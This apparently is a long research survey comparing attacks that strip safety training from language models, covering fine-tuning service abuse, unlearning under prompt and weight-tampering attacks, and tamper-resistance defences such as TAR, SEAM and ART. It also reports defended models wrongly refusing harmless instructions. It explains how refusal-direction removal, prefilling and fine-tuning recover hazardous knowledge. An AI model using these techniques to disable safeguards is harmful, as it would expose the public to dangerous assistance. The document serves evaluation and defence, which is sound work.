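In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy and colleagues argue that a simple output filter would have stopped their attacks on closed models, but they did not test this. They also criticise developers for not using such a filter.

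Results from other attacks suggest that output filters help but do not stop every attack. When Kazdan and colleagues filtered open-weight models' answers with Llama Guard, their deeper attack still succeeded 31% to 47% of the time. They think the refusal at the start of each answer misled the filter. *TrojanPraise* (2026), which attacked GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 through a commercial fine-tuning service, also found that the filters in place did not fully remove the threat.

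Providers can also restrict who may fine-tune a model. Suspending an account is a weak deterrent if the same person can open another. Checking customers' identities would make that harder and would not depend on recognising harmful data. But it would delay honest customers, and an attacker could still use a stolen account.

### What stricter checks cost customers

Legitimate fine-tuning can use data that looks harmful, and it can also weaken a model's refusals. Egler and colleagues' harmless examples included a model trained on insecure code for teaching and another trained on Kashmiri, a language with little training data. The agent sometimes gave both models high risk scores. The Kashmiri model occasionally answered harmful requests, but its answers were incoherent or not very useful. A provider that blocked every such model would make fine-tuning less useful for people such as security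 teachers and speakers of less common languages.

Customers have complained about existing checks. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user says that OpenAI rejected clean data as unsafe without explaining why, and another says that it blocked a dataset a month after accepting it. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer training GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analysis says that the model failed OpenAI's safety tests even with a dataset and settings that had passed before. According to a reply, OpenAI had released an update to fix the problem. We can't tell from these reports how common such errors are, but the risk of more of them might make a provider hesitate to lower its thresholds further.

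### Developers' responses and later tests

Murphy and colleagues shared their findings with some of the affected companies before publication, to give them time to add safeguards. OpenAI paid Kazdan and colleagues a bug bounty for reporting their attack.

The identity attack worked on most requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, but Kazdan and colleagues later found that it succeeded on only 1.3% of requests with GPT-4o, compared with 8.6% before fine-tuning. They suspect that OpenAI had applied stricter moderation to fine-tuned models. However, Egler and colleagues included a working version among their eight attacks in October 2025, so OpenAI had not blocked every form of it. The two groups used different training data, and Egler and colleagues attacked several OpenAI models.

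Egler and colleagues did not test jailbreak-tuning, so their results cannot show whether the companies fixed that weakness after Murphy and colleagues' warning. However, Egler and colleagues found that other attacks could still get through OpenAI's checks several months after the warning.

### Which models customers can fine-tune in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning platform. Since May 7, 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start. Since July 2, the company has also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027. Fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on January 14, 2027.

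Even the remaining customers cannot fine-tune OpenAI's newest models. In mid-2026, the company offered ordinary fine-tuning only for GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* listed only o4-mini for a second method, which rewards a model using a scoring program the customer provides. Neither list included a GPT-5 or GPT-6 model.

OpenAI's closing dates apply to its own platform. Microsoft runs a separate service, which in 2025 offered fine-tuning of all the GPT-4.1 models from more than 25 regions. Anthropic's and Google's fine-tuning offers may have changed since the Future of Life Institute listed them in July 2025.

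OpenAI does not present the closure as a safety measure, but closing self-service fine-tuning will prevent new attacks through that platform more reliably than screening has. It also removes the service for every honest customer. If OpenAI later offers fine-tuning for a more capable model, it will again need checks that can distinguish attackers from honest customers.

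## Sixty-five models under input attacks and weight changes

The researchers who attacked fine-tuning services mostly used different models, requests and judges from those who attacked prompts, so comparing their results reveals little about whether a safeguard that resists one kind of attack also resists the other. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds on the same 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2024. Each version had gone through unlearning aimed at biology that could help someone make a weapon. The researchers attacked every version with five methods that change only the prompt and six that change the model's weights or internal activity.

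WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on dangerous biology, was the measure of knowledge. Each question has a fixed correct answer, so the results do not depend on a judge. Guessing gives a score of about 25%, and the original Llama scored 70%. A successful attack raises an unlearned model's score back towards 70%. The test does not measure whether a person could use the answers to do harm.

### Eight unlearning methods and one score

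Seven of the eight methods keep the model's behaviour on harmless text roughly constant while disrupting how it processes hazardous text. The eighth, TAR, also trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks.

| Method | What the training does |
|---|---|
| Gradient Difference | Makes the model worse at predicting hazardous text and keeps it good at predicting harmless text |
| RMU (Random Misdirection for Unlearning) | Disturbs the model's internal activity on hazardous text and preserves it on harmless text |
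| RMU+LAT | Does the same while an adversary interferes with the model's internal activity |
| RepNoise | Makes internal activity on hazardous text resemble random noise |
| ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) | Teaches the model to imitate someone who does not know the subject |
| Representation Rerouting | Moves internal activity on hazardous text in directions unrelated to the original ones |
| TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) | Trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks |
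| PB&J (PullBack & proJect) | Alters internal activity in the ways that most harm answers on hazardous topics and least affect other answers |

For each method, Che and colleagues used up to 1,600 passages of hazardous biology and up to 1,600 from Wikipedia. They saved each method's model at eight evenly spaced points during training, which gave 64 versions. Earlier versions had undergone less unlearning than later ones. The 65th was a TAR model that its developers had already published.

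A model can do badly on WMDP-Bio because it has forgotten dangerous biology or because the training has damaged it in general. The researchers therefore calculated an unlearning score, which subtracts the loss of general usefulness from the loss of dangerous knowledge:

unlearning score = [(W_original − W_unlearned) − (U_original − U_unlearned)] / (W_original − 0.25)

W is accuracy on WMDP-Bio, and 0.25 is the accuracy from guessing. U is a weighted average of three tests of general ability. MMLU and AGIEval, both multiple-choice, each count for a quarter. MT-Bench, which rates written answers, counts for half because it also measures fluency. The original model scores 0, and a model would score 1 if its accuracy on dangerous biology fell to the level of guessing and it lost no general ability.

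Representation Rerouting lowered W from 0.70 to 0.26 and U by only 0.01, so its score was (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or 0.96. TAR lowered W by 0.42, almost as much, but also lowered U by 0.38, so its score was 0.09.

TAR and Gradient Difference damaged the models' ability to write. The resulting models scored 0.12 and 0.13 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.78 for the original model, and Che and colleagues give 0.10 as the baseline for guessing. When the researchers read the output, they found that these models often struggled to produce fluent text.

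### Eleven attacks

| Attack | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| *Input-space attacks* | |
| GCG | Replaces tokens in the prompt one at a time, guided by the model's gradients |
| AutoPrompt | Runs an earlier form of the same gradient-guided search |
| BEAST | Builds a string of tokens guided by the model's own token probabilities |
| PAIR | Has a second language model write an addition to the prompt and revise it according to the results |
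| Human prompt | Puts a handwritten passage before the question |
| *Tampering attacks* | |
| Embedding perturbation | Alters the numbers that represent the prompt's tokens as they enter the model |
| Latent perturbation | Alters the model's internal activity at its fifth layer |
| Pruning | Deletes the 15% of weights that matter least |
| Benign fine-tuning | Trains a small set of added weights on Wikipedia text |
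| LoRA fine-tuning | Trains a small set of added weights on biology papers |
| Full fine-tuning | Trains all the weights on biology papers |

An input-space attack changes only the prompt, but it may still require access to the model's weights. GCG and AutoPrompt, for example, use the weights to calculate gradients. These experiments therefore compare changes to the prompt with changes to the model. They do not compare an attacker who has only chat access with one who holds the weights.

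Each attack had to find a single change that worked for every question. Che and colleagues imposed this rule so that a higher score would reflect recovered knowledge, because a prompt tailored to one question might just push the model towards the correct letter. For the same reason, they kept BEAST's search from picking up hints in the answer options by putting its string between the question and the options. The single-change rule also handicaps the input attacks, since a real attacker can write a new prompt for each question. The researchers tried two other attacks, translating the questions and filling the prompt with examples, but dropped them because they consistently failed.

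Fine-tuning did not have a larger computing budget than the input attacks. GCG needed 5,120 to 25,600 runs of the model to build each attack and PAIR needed 1,920, while Che and colleagues list 1 to 16 training steps for each fine-tuning attack.

### How the ranking changed

For each method, the table below shows the version with the highest unlearning score. The method ranked 1 left the least knowledge for the best attack to recover.

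| Method | Unlearning score | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Rank, input | Rank, tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Difference | 0.17 | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1 | 7 |
| Representation Rerouting | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% | 2 | 6 |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% | 3 | 1 |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 29% | 30% | 65% | 4 | 5 |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 31% | 32% | 64% | 5 | 3.5 |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6 | 2 |
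| ELM | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7 | 8 |
| RMU+LAT | 0.73 | 32% | 39% | 64% | 8 | 3.5 |
| *Original Llama* | 0.00 | 70% | 75% | 71% | – | – |

None of the models scored above 39% under the input attacks, so a tester who ran only those attacks would have concluded that all eight methods had removed most of the knowledge. Under tampering, seven of the eight models scored 57% or more. ELM, which had the second-highest unlearning score, recovered completely.

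The order changed as well. Gradient Difference fell from first place to seventh, and RMU rose from sixth to second. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for identical order to −1 for reversed order. If d is the difference between a method's two ranks and n is the number of methods, then:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n × (n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 96.5) / (8 × 63) ≈ −0.15

With only eight methods, a correlation would have to be beyond about ±0.74 to be unlikely by chance, so −0.15 is not evidence that methods that resist prompts better are worse at resisting tampering. But a correlation this weak means a developer could not have used the ranking for prompt resistance to predict the ranking for tampering resistance. Without TAR and Gradient Difference, the two methods that damaged the models' fluency, the correlation is about −0.2.

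Five methods finished between 64% and 67% under tampering, so a repeat of the experiment could easily rank them differently. RMU's advantage over those five is larger, at seven points or more. TAR's is larger still, but the TAR model can barely write, so it is of little use to anyone, including an attacker. Struppek and colleagues found similar changes in ranking between plain requests and prefilling, but they compared different models rather than different ways of training the same model.

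### Recovered or newly taught

Fine-tuning on biology papers might raise a model's score by teaching it biology. If so, the unlearning could have worked, and the attacker would have supplied the missing knowledge. This matters especially for closed models, because a person who can only write prompts cannot extract knowledge that a tester added by fine-tuning.

The best tampering attack raised scores by 31 to 47 points for the unlearned models other than TAR, but by only one point for the original Llama. The original Llama had not undergone unlearning and still got 30% of the questions wrong, so it had room to improve. Teaching the models new material is therefore unlikely to explain gains as large as those in the unlearned models.

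The speed of recovery supports the same conclusion. In one attack, Che and colleagues trained the models for a single step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology, and accuracy rose by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. A single step on non-hazardous text could hardly have taught a model that much about dangerous biology.

The researchers report that fine-tuning could reliably undo the best unlearning within 16 steps and with at most 128 examples, but their list of settings includes four attacks with 400 examples and 25 or 50 steps. Some of the highest scores in the table may have come from these longer attacks, but the single-step result does not depend on them.

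Benign fine-tuning is a stricter control because Wikipedia text is even further from the subject of the test, so any large gain must come from knowledge the model already had. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of an RMU model's hazardous abilities. They concluded that unlearning was not meaningfully more robust than refusal training, since both mainly hide knowledge without removing it.

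*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), a benchmark study, found that retraining on the forgotten subject weakened unlearning more than fine-tuning on other subjects did. Some of the difference could come from the model learning the subject anew from the retraining text, or relevant text may reverse the original change more efficiently.

TAR was the only method that resisted most of the fine-tuning attacks. According to the paper's text, only one of the nine attacks raised TAR's score by more than ten points, but the published results for its best version show a maximum gain of eight. Che and colleagues do not consider this resistance remarkable because the model had so little capability left.

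### How attacks can correlate when the rankings do not

Across all 65 versions, Che and colleagues found that four tampering attacks (embedding perturbation, latent perturbation, pruning and benign fine-tuning) tended to do well on the same models as the input attacks. This seems at first to contradict the rank correlation of −0.15.

The two results can both hold partly because the 65 versions include weak and strong applications of each method. The researchers calculated the correlation from the increase in accuracy that each attack caused. A version saved early in training may still retain most of the biology knowledge, which leaves little for any attack to recover. A version saved late has more hidden knowledge, so there is more for every attack to recover. This variation in strength can therefore produce a correlation between two attacks even if the method that best resists one is not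 the method that best resists the other.

Four invented models show how this works:

| Invented model | Gain from an input attack | Gain from tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Method A, weak dose | 1 point | 8 points |
| Method B, weak dose | 2 points | 6 points |
| Method A, strong dose | 5 points | 40 points |
| Method B, strong dose | 8 points | 30 points |

At each dose, method A resists the input attack better and method B resists tampering better. The correlation between the two columns is still about 0.78, because both gains are much larger at the strong dose. A developer could use the tampering result to tell a strong dose from a weak one, but would choose the wrong method by relying on it if they were mainly concerned about input attacks.

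Che and colleagues gave more weight to models with high unlearning scores, which reduces but does not remove the influence of the weakly trained versions. They do not report the correlation among strongly trained versions alone, so the size of the remaining influence is unknown.

The two results also concern different attacks. The tampering ranking uses the strongest attack on each model, which was generally LoRA or full fine-tuning on biology papers. The other four tampering attacks tracked the input attacks more closely than these two did. In a cluster analysis, pruning and benign fine-tuning behaved most like PAIR, BEAST and the human prompt, while LoRA and full fine-tuning differed from the input attacks and from each other.

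Ranking the eight methods by gain instead of final accuracy changes the correlation from −0.15 to about 0.3. For example, ELM rose from 24% to 38% under the best input attack, a gain of 14 points, while RMU+LAT rose from 32% to 39%, a gain of seven. A correlation of 0.3 is still compatible with chance, but the change shows that the exact figure is not very reliable.

### Three components and what they can show

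Che and colleagues also looked for structure in the results using principal component analysis, which replaces many related measurements with a few combined ones that keep as much of the variation as possible. Each model had 11 measurements, one for each attack. Three combined measurements accounted for 89% of the variation.

The researchers took this as a sign that different attacks exploit models through related mechanisms, and Casper (2025) makes the same point in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk about the study. But elsewhere in the paper, the researchers use the correlations between individual attacks to suggest that the tampering attacks work through different mechanisms. The input attacks correlated strongly with one another, from 0.78 to 0.97, while the tampering attacks had weaker and more varied correlations, both with one another and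 with the input attacks.

The 89% figure is weak evidence for a shared mechanism. Five of the 11 measurements came from input attacks that gave similar results, so one component could capture most of their variation. Differences in dose would also make all 11 rise and fall together. The first component separated LoRA and full fine-tuning from the other nine attacks, which fits the view that fine-tuning on relevant text works differently from the other attacks.

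One attack can still help predict another's success even if the two work through different mechanisms. Che and colleagues tested this by using the results of a few attacks to predict the success of the strongest input attack. They checked each prediction on models from an unlearning method that they had not used to make it. With four attacks as predictors, allowing tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83. Allowing them did not consistently improve predictions for the average input attack.

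The researchers think the improvement could be larger for a new kind of prompt. The results of GCG and AutoPrompt, the two strongest input attacks, had a correlation of 0.88, so a tester who had run one knew a good deal about the other. A future attack might resemble neither. The researchers' view is reasonable, but their experiment could not test it.

### Fine-tuning as a cautious estimate

Che and colleagues propose that developers fine-tune their AI models to see how much harmful ability comes back, then treat the result as a cautious estimate of what an unforeseen prompt might achieve. They recommend this even for closed models, whose users can only send prompts.

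Their main evidence is that the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of the five input attacks on 64 of the 65 models. They also ran a harder test, using a private prompt attack that co-authors at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) kept from the rest of the team. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. On the other five, a developer who relied on fine-tuning alone would have underestimated what the private attack could do. Only pruning and benign fine-tuning still clearly correlated with the private attack's success.

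The counts of 64 and 60 are weaker evidence than they would be for unrelated models. All 65 versions came from one base model, and 64 of them came from eight training runs. Versions saved one after another in the same run are likely to respond alike. The researchers acknowledge that the data points are not independent and do not treat their p-values as formal tests. They also caution that other models may behave differently. A larger model could store knowledge differently or be better or worse at following an elaborate prompt.

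The estimate may not apply to other questions either. Models' scores on AISI's own test of dangerous biology had a correlation of 0.64 with their WMDP-Bio scores. After Che and colleagues accounted for that relationship, the WMDP-Bio gains from most tampering attacks predicted little about scores on AISI's test, with pruning and benign fine-tuning again the exceptions. A developer would therefore need to repeat the fine-tuning test for each type of harm.

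In a second set of experiments, Che and colleagues tested refusals by attacking nine published versions of the same Llama model, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with everything. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT. Fine-tuning did better than the best of the five input attacks on all eight models trained to refuse.

They then tried Cascade, a private attack by the security company Haize Labs that runs over several turns of conversation. Fine-tuning did not generally do better than Cascade, although the two tended to succeed on the same models. Because Cascade needs only a conversation, this result is the most direct evidence against treating fine-tuning as an upper limit. The comparison was uneven, however, because the fine-tuned models received just one message per request. Zhan and colleagues found in 2023 that a fine-tuned GPT-4 gave information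 about weapons only after several turns, so a cautious test should combine fine-tuning with the best available conversation attacks.

An attacker with the weights could use either kind of attack, so taking the highest result across both would also cover models like the original Llama, on which the best input attack reached 75% and the best tampering attack 71%.

### What the estimate would mean for a closed model

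For the seven methods other than TAR, the best tampering result was 23 to 40 points higher than the best input result. Representation Rerouting held the score to 28% under input attacks, but the cautious estimate would be 66%, almost the same as for a model with no unlearning. A developer who relied on the estimate would treat those two models as about equally dangerous. That would be correct if the weights leaked, but if they stayed secure, the developer might be giving up real protection against input attacks, unless someone later found a much better prompt.

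Casper argues for the more demanding standard. He says in his talk that fine-tuning attacks have worked at least as well as any other method for bringing out a hidden harmful ability, even one behind an unknown trigger. He proposes that resistance to fine-tuning on a few examples could be the basis of a safety case for a closed model (a structured argument that the model is safe to release). A user is unlikely to bring the ability back through prompts if the developer cannot do so by changing the weights.

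Passing a fine-tuning test would be much more informative than failing one. Failure shows that the knowledge is still in the model, but it is weak evidence about whether a prompt can elicit it. A pass would be good evidence that the knowledge is gone or very hard to reach, if the fine-tuning was strong and the model still worked. None of the eight methods met both conditions, so Che and colleagues could not observe how well a pass predicts safety.

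Whether a model passes also depends on how many attack settings the tester tries. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) attacked several publicly available unlearned models, including some that Che and colleagues had released, by training them on hazardous biology at a range of learning rates. None of the unlearning methods prevented recovery when the learning rate was varied enough. A developer who tried only one setting might record a pass that another setting would overturn.

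The test requires white-box access or a fine-tuning service, so the developer can run it but most outside evaluators cannot. To test a closed model, outside evaluators would need the kind of access that Charnock and colleagues include only in their highest level, or a developer willing to run the fine-tuning for them.

*TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of tampering attacks and measures both harmfulness and general ability afterwards, so a tester can see whether a model resisted an attack or stopped working. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) tests its method against fine-tuning on the forgotten material and leaves jailbreaks to future work. Che and colleagues' eight methods ranked so differently under the two kinds of attack that a good result against fine-tuning would not show that the new method also compares well with others against prompts.

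## Defences built to survive changes to the weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any protection has to be in the weights themselves and survive an attacker who can change them. Some researchers have tried to achieve this by training a model against simulated attacks. Others have tried to make harmful training ruin the model, or to keep dangerous material out of its original training data.

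### Rehearsing the attack

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), the best-known rehearsal method. Training started from a model that had already gone through unlearning or refusal training. Each further training step simulated an attacker fine-tuning the model for 64 steps, measured how dangerous the attacked version had become, and adjusted the original weights so that a similar attack would achieve less.

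TAR looks for weights θ that minimise:

λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over different attacks. L_TR is high when the attack has worked, L_retain is high when the model has lost ordinary abilities, and the two λs set the balance between them. The second loss is:

L_retain(θ) = L_LM(θ) + ‖h(θ) − h(start)‖²

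L_LM is the usual loss for predicting harmless text. The other term penalises any change in the model's internal activity on that text since the start of TAR training.

TAR calculates the gradient on the attacked version of the model and applies it directly to the original, because calculating exactly how each original weight affects the model 64 steps later would take a great deal of computation.

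The choice of L_TR mattered. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the attacked model for being uncertain, with its probability spread over many possible next tokens. This eventually held back the simulated attacker throughout the attack. They chose this reward because, when they tried making the attacker's own training loss as high as possible, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack and the attacker quickly recovered. For refusals, they rewarded the attacked model for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

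They tested the knowledge version on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. In the table, dangerous knowledge means accuracy on WMDP, where random guessing scores 25%, and general ability means accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects.

| Subject | Dangerous knowledge, no defence | TAR, before attack | TAR, average after attack | General ability, no defence | General ability, TAR |
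|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

By comparison, RMU, an unlearning method that doesn't rehearse attacks, rose from 31.2% to 64.9% on biology. But these figures are averages, and Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was less consistent against attacks that train only a small set of added weights, and against some learning rates not included in its rehearsal.

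TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. Across five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the same Llama model with ordinary refusal training. The TAR model also scored lower on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, at 6.3 out of 10 compared with 8.1.

### Small changes to the attack

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested two published defences, the biology version of TAR and RepNoise, using the models their developers had released. They quote a claim that TAR resists 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, though the current version of the TAR paper claims hundreds. RepNoise's developers had reported that it still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

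The original RepNoise test always presented the attacker's training examples in the same order. Qi, Wei and colleagues kept the same model, data, code and settings, but shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. They report that different random orders alone made both RepNoise and TAR fail in some runs. An attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result, so an unreliable attack is still a serious threat.

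Other small changes greatly altered the results, including running the same attack with different training software, changing the learning rate schedule, and slightly rewording the test prompt. The effect of rewording suggests that a low WMDP score may partly reflect a model's trouble with the question format. Qi, Wei and colleagues also found that WMDP scores sometimes did not track whether a model had lost a type of dangerous knowledge.

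They do not conclude that the defences are worthless, since a defence that fails against a determined attacker may still make attacks harder for others. They advise limiting claims to a stated kind of attack. They compare this with the rating of a safe, which may certify only that an expert with common tools needs more than 15 minutes to open it.

### Making harmful training destructive

The earlier defences were particularly vulnerable to higher learning rates and larger harmful datasets. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents SEAM, a defence against attackers who use them. SEAM lets the attacker train the model but is designed to make that training destroy the model's general abilities.

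Let g_a be the gradient of the model's loss on harmful answers, and g_b the gradient of its loss on harmless ones. An attacker's training step changes the weights from θ to θ − ηg_a, where η is the learning rate. For a small step, the effect on the harmless loss is approximately:

change in harmless loss ≈ −η × ‖g_a‖ × ‖g_b‖ × cos(g_a, g_b)

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A negative cosine means that every step towards harmful answers makes ordinary answers worse. SEAM therefore includes the cosine in its loss:

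L = L_UL + α × L_UP + β × cos(g_a, g_b)

L_UL is an unlearning term that makes harmful answers less likely. The attacker then needs more steps to bring those answers back, and each extra step does further damage. L_UP trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and α and β set the balance. Minimising the cosine directly would require second derivatives across billions of weights, so SEAM estimates the cosine's gradient by shifting the weights slightly and measuring how g_a and g_b change.

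Wang and colleagues mainly tested Llama-2-7B, using BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers covering 14 categories of harm. In one experiment, they trained SEAM on seven categories and attacked it with data from the other seven. The harmfulness score below is a classifier's average rating, not an attack success rate. Ability is the average score on four general tests.

| Attacker's learning rate | Ordinary model, harmfulness | Ordinary model, ability | SEAM, harmfulness | SEAM, ability |
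|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0 | 51.6 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
| 0.00002 | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| 0.00005 | 78.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| 0.00008 | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| 0.0001 | 79.6 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| 0.0002 | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The strongest attacks left the model harmless because it could do very little. The gentlest attack was the most successful, and it narrowly met the criteria for a compromised model that Wang and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper, which are harmfulness above 10 and ability still above 30.

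Customers could still train the model for harmless purposes. After fine-tuning, it classified the sentiment of film reviews as well as the ordinary model did, and it scored 17.3% on school mathematics, against the ordinary model's 18.8%. When the researchers removed the cosine term, harmful training no longer damaged the model's abilities, so the opposed gradients seem to cause the collapse. They leave open whether an attacker could train the model for one harmful task while deliberately preserving its other abilities.

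### Removing the refusal direction

Both methods assume that the attacker will train the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) instead tests refusal-direction removal and prefilling, which exploits the fact that refusals depend on a reply's opening words.

Each layer of a model represents a request as a list of thousands of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that one direction in this space largely controls refusal. Researchers can estimate it by averaging these numbers over many harmful requests and subtracting the average over harmless ones. They then edit the weights so that the part of the arrow along this direction no longer affects a layer.

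Suppose the model's activity consisted of only two numbers, and the first measured how far it pointed in the refusal direction. The edit would turn (3, 4) into (0, 4). The model would lose the signal to refuse but keep the second number, which might carry the subject of the request. The attacker needs no harmful answers to find the direction and does no training.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav trained their own TAR and SEAM versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These are the attack success rates on BeaverTails, according to the HarmBench classifier:

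| Model | No attack | Prefilling | Refusal-direction removal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |

A tester who sent only plain requests would have judged SEAM the safest of the three. But removing its refusal direction made it almost as unsafe as ordinary Llama without triggering the collapse. SEAM's MMLU score fell only from 63.0% to 61.5% after a single edit. This is expected from SEAM's loss, because the damage comes from training steps along the harmful gradient, and the edit takes no such steps.

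The figures for refusal-direction removal depend on the attack budget. Kuo, Smith and Yadav made 96 edits, one for each combination of layer and strength, and counted a request as successful if any edit worked. The single edit that had done best on a separate set of requests succeeded 58% of the time on SEAM but only 6% on TAR, barely above the rate with no attack. Someone with the weights can easily make all 96 edits, but would then have to pick out the useful answers.

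Prefilling may look weak here because the researchers used one generic opening for every request. Struppek and colleagues had found such openings far less effective than their best strategy. On the 3-billion-parameter SEAM model, the same prefill raised the success rate from 3% to 20%, and also removing the refusal direction raised it to 80%.

### How far TAR's advantage extends

SEAM also did badly on two other sets of requests, with attack success rates of 96% on AdvBench and 93% on HarmBench after refusal-direction removal. For TAR, the paper gives a HarmBench rate of 33% in the main results but 77% in the comparison of attack budgets, apparently for the same 96 edits. The two AdvBench figures are 62% and 68%. Only the BeaverTails result is the same in both places, so it is the safest basis for comparing the two defences.

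Even on BeaverTails, TAR's large advantage did not appear in every experiment. In separate training runs on the same Llama model, refusal-direction removal succeeded 83% of the time on TAR and 98% on SEAM. On Gemma3-1B, a smaller model from Google, the rates were 76% and 80%. Training details may explain some of this inconsistency, since TAR simulated attacks of only 4 to 16 steps in the main experiment, compared with 64 in Tamirisa and colleagues' work. The 26% therefore describes one trained model and is a poor estimate of how well TAR works in general.

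Kuo, Smith and Yadav also examined the internal activity of an ordinary 1-billion-parameter Llama after they removed its refusal direction. Before the model replied, this activity clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones. As it wrote, the activity for successfully attacked requests moved towards the harmless group. The model refused every harmful request whose activity stayed separate, but it also refused several whose activity had moved. Losing the separation therefore seems to make compliance possible but not certain.

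### The cost to ordinary use

Both defences made the 8-billion-parameter Llama somewhat worse for honest users. Kuo, Smith and Yadav gave the models ordinary instructions from Alpaca and measured how often the models wrongly refused and how closely their answers matched reference answers on ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score.

| Model | Harmless instructions refused | ROUGE-L | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
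| Ordinary Llama | 0.1% | 31.6 | 68.0% |
| SEAM | 2.6% | 31.3 | 63.0% |
| TAR | 2.4% | 28.9 | 47.4% |

TAR lost more than 20 points on MMLU, so some of its resistance may come from being a weaker model. The same concern applied to the TAR model that Che and colleagues tested, which could barely write. Removing the refusal direction did not restore TAR's abilities. Its MMLU score rose by only one point, and its ROUGE-L score fell to 21.6.

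### Rehearsing refusal-direction removal

The proposed remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), applies TAR's idea to a different attack. At each training step, it finds the layer where removing the refusal direction would make harmful answers most likely. It makes that edit on a temporary version of the model, with weights θ̃, then changes the original weights to make harmful answers less likely after the edit. The losses are:

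L_AR = −log[CE(θ̃, harmful answers) + ε]

L_ret = CE(θ, desired answers)

CE is the ordinary training loss, which is high when the model gives an answer a low probability. Minimising L_AR therefore makes harmful answers less likely in the edited model. The small number ε keeps the logarithm from becoming infinite. L_ret keeps the desired answers likely in the unedited model.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested ART on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, alone and combined with the other defences. An attacker can choose between fine-tuning and refusal-direction removal, so the last column gives the higher of the two success rates.

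| Model | Fine-tuning | Refusal-direction removal | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 76.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% | 76.8% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% | 67.0% |

ART did nothing to stop fine-tuning, and the best combination still failed on two-thirds of the requests. Fine-tuning's 73.4% success rate against SEAM looks far worse than the result in Wang and colleagues' tests, but it does not measure whether the model kept its general abilities, which SEAM is meant to destroy.

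On Gemma3-1B, ART cut the success rate of refusal-direction removal from 93% to 49%, but raised the share of harmless instructions the model refused from 0% to 11%. Adding ART to TAR, however, lowered that share from 13.5% to 5%. The tests used the kind of edit that ART trains the model to resist, so an attacker who looked for a different direction, or removed several at once, might do better.

### Benchmarks of tamper resistance

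*TamperBench*, an independent test of several defences under the same attacks, avoids some of the problems that Qi, Wei and colleagues found. It ran eight kinds of fine-tuning and one attack on internal activity against 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. For each pairing of model and attack, a program tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result, excluding any that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10%.

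Without that limit, the most harmful fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B had an MMLU-Pro score of 18%, down from 59%.

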